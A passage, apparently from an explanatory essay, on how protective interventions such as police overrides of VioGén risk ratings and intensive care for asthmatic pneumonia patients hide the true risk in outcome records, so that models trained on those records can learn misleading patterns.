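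| 2HELPS2B | Unknown | Doctors may monitor some low-risk patients for too long |

Outcomes do not establish whether an override was right either, because the decision changes them. Suppose an officer raises a woman's risk level from low to high, the police protect her, and her former partner stays away. The record shows a high rating and no attack, so the override looks needless even though it may have prevented an attack. The rule-learning program went wrong on the pneumonia data for the same reason, since intensive care had prevented the deaths that would have revealed the danger of asthma. A new version of VioGén trained on such records could learn to lower the risk level of women whom the police had protected well.
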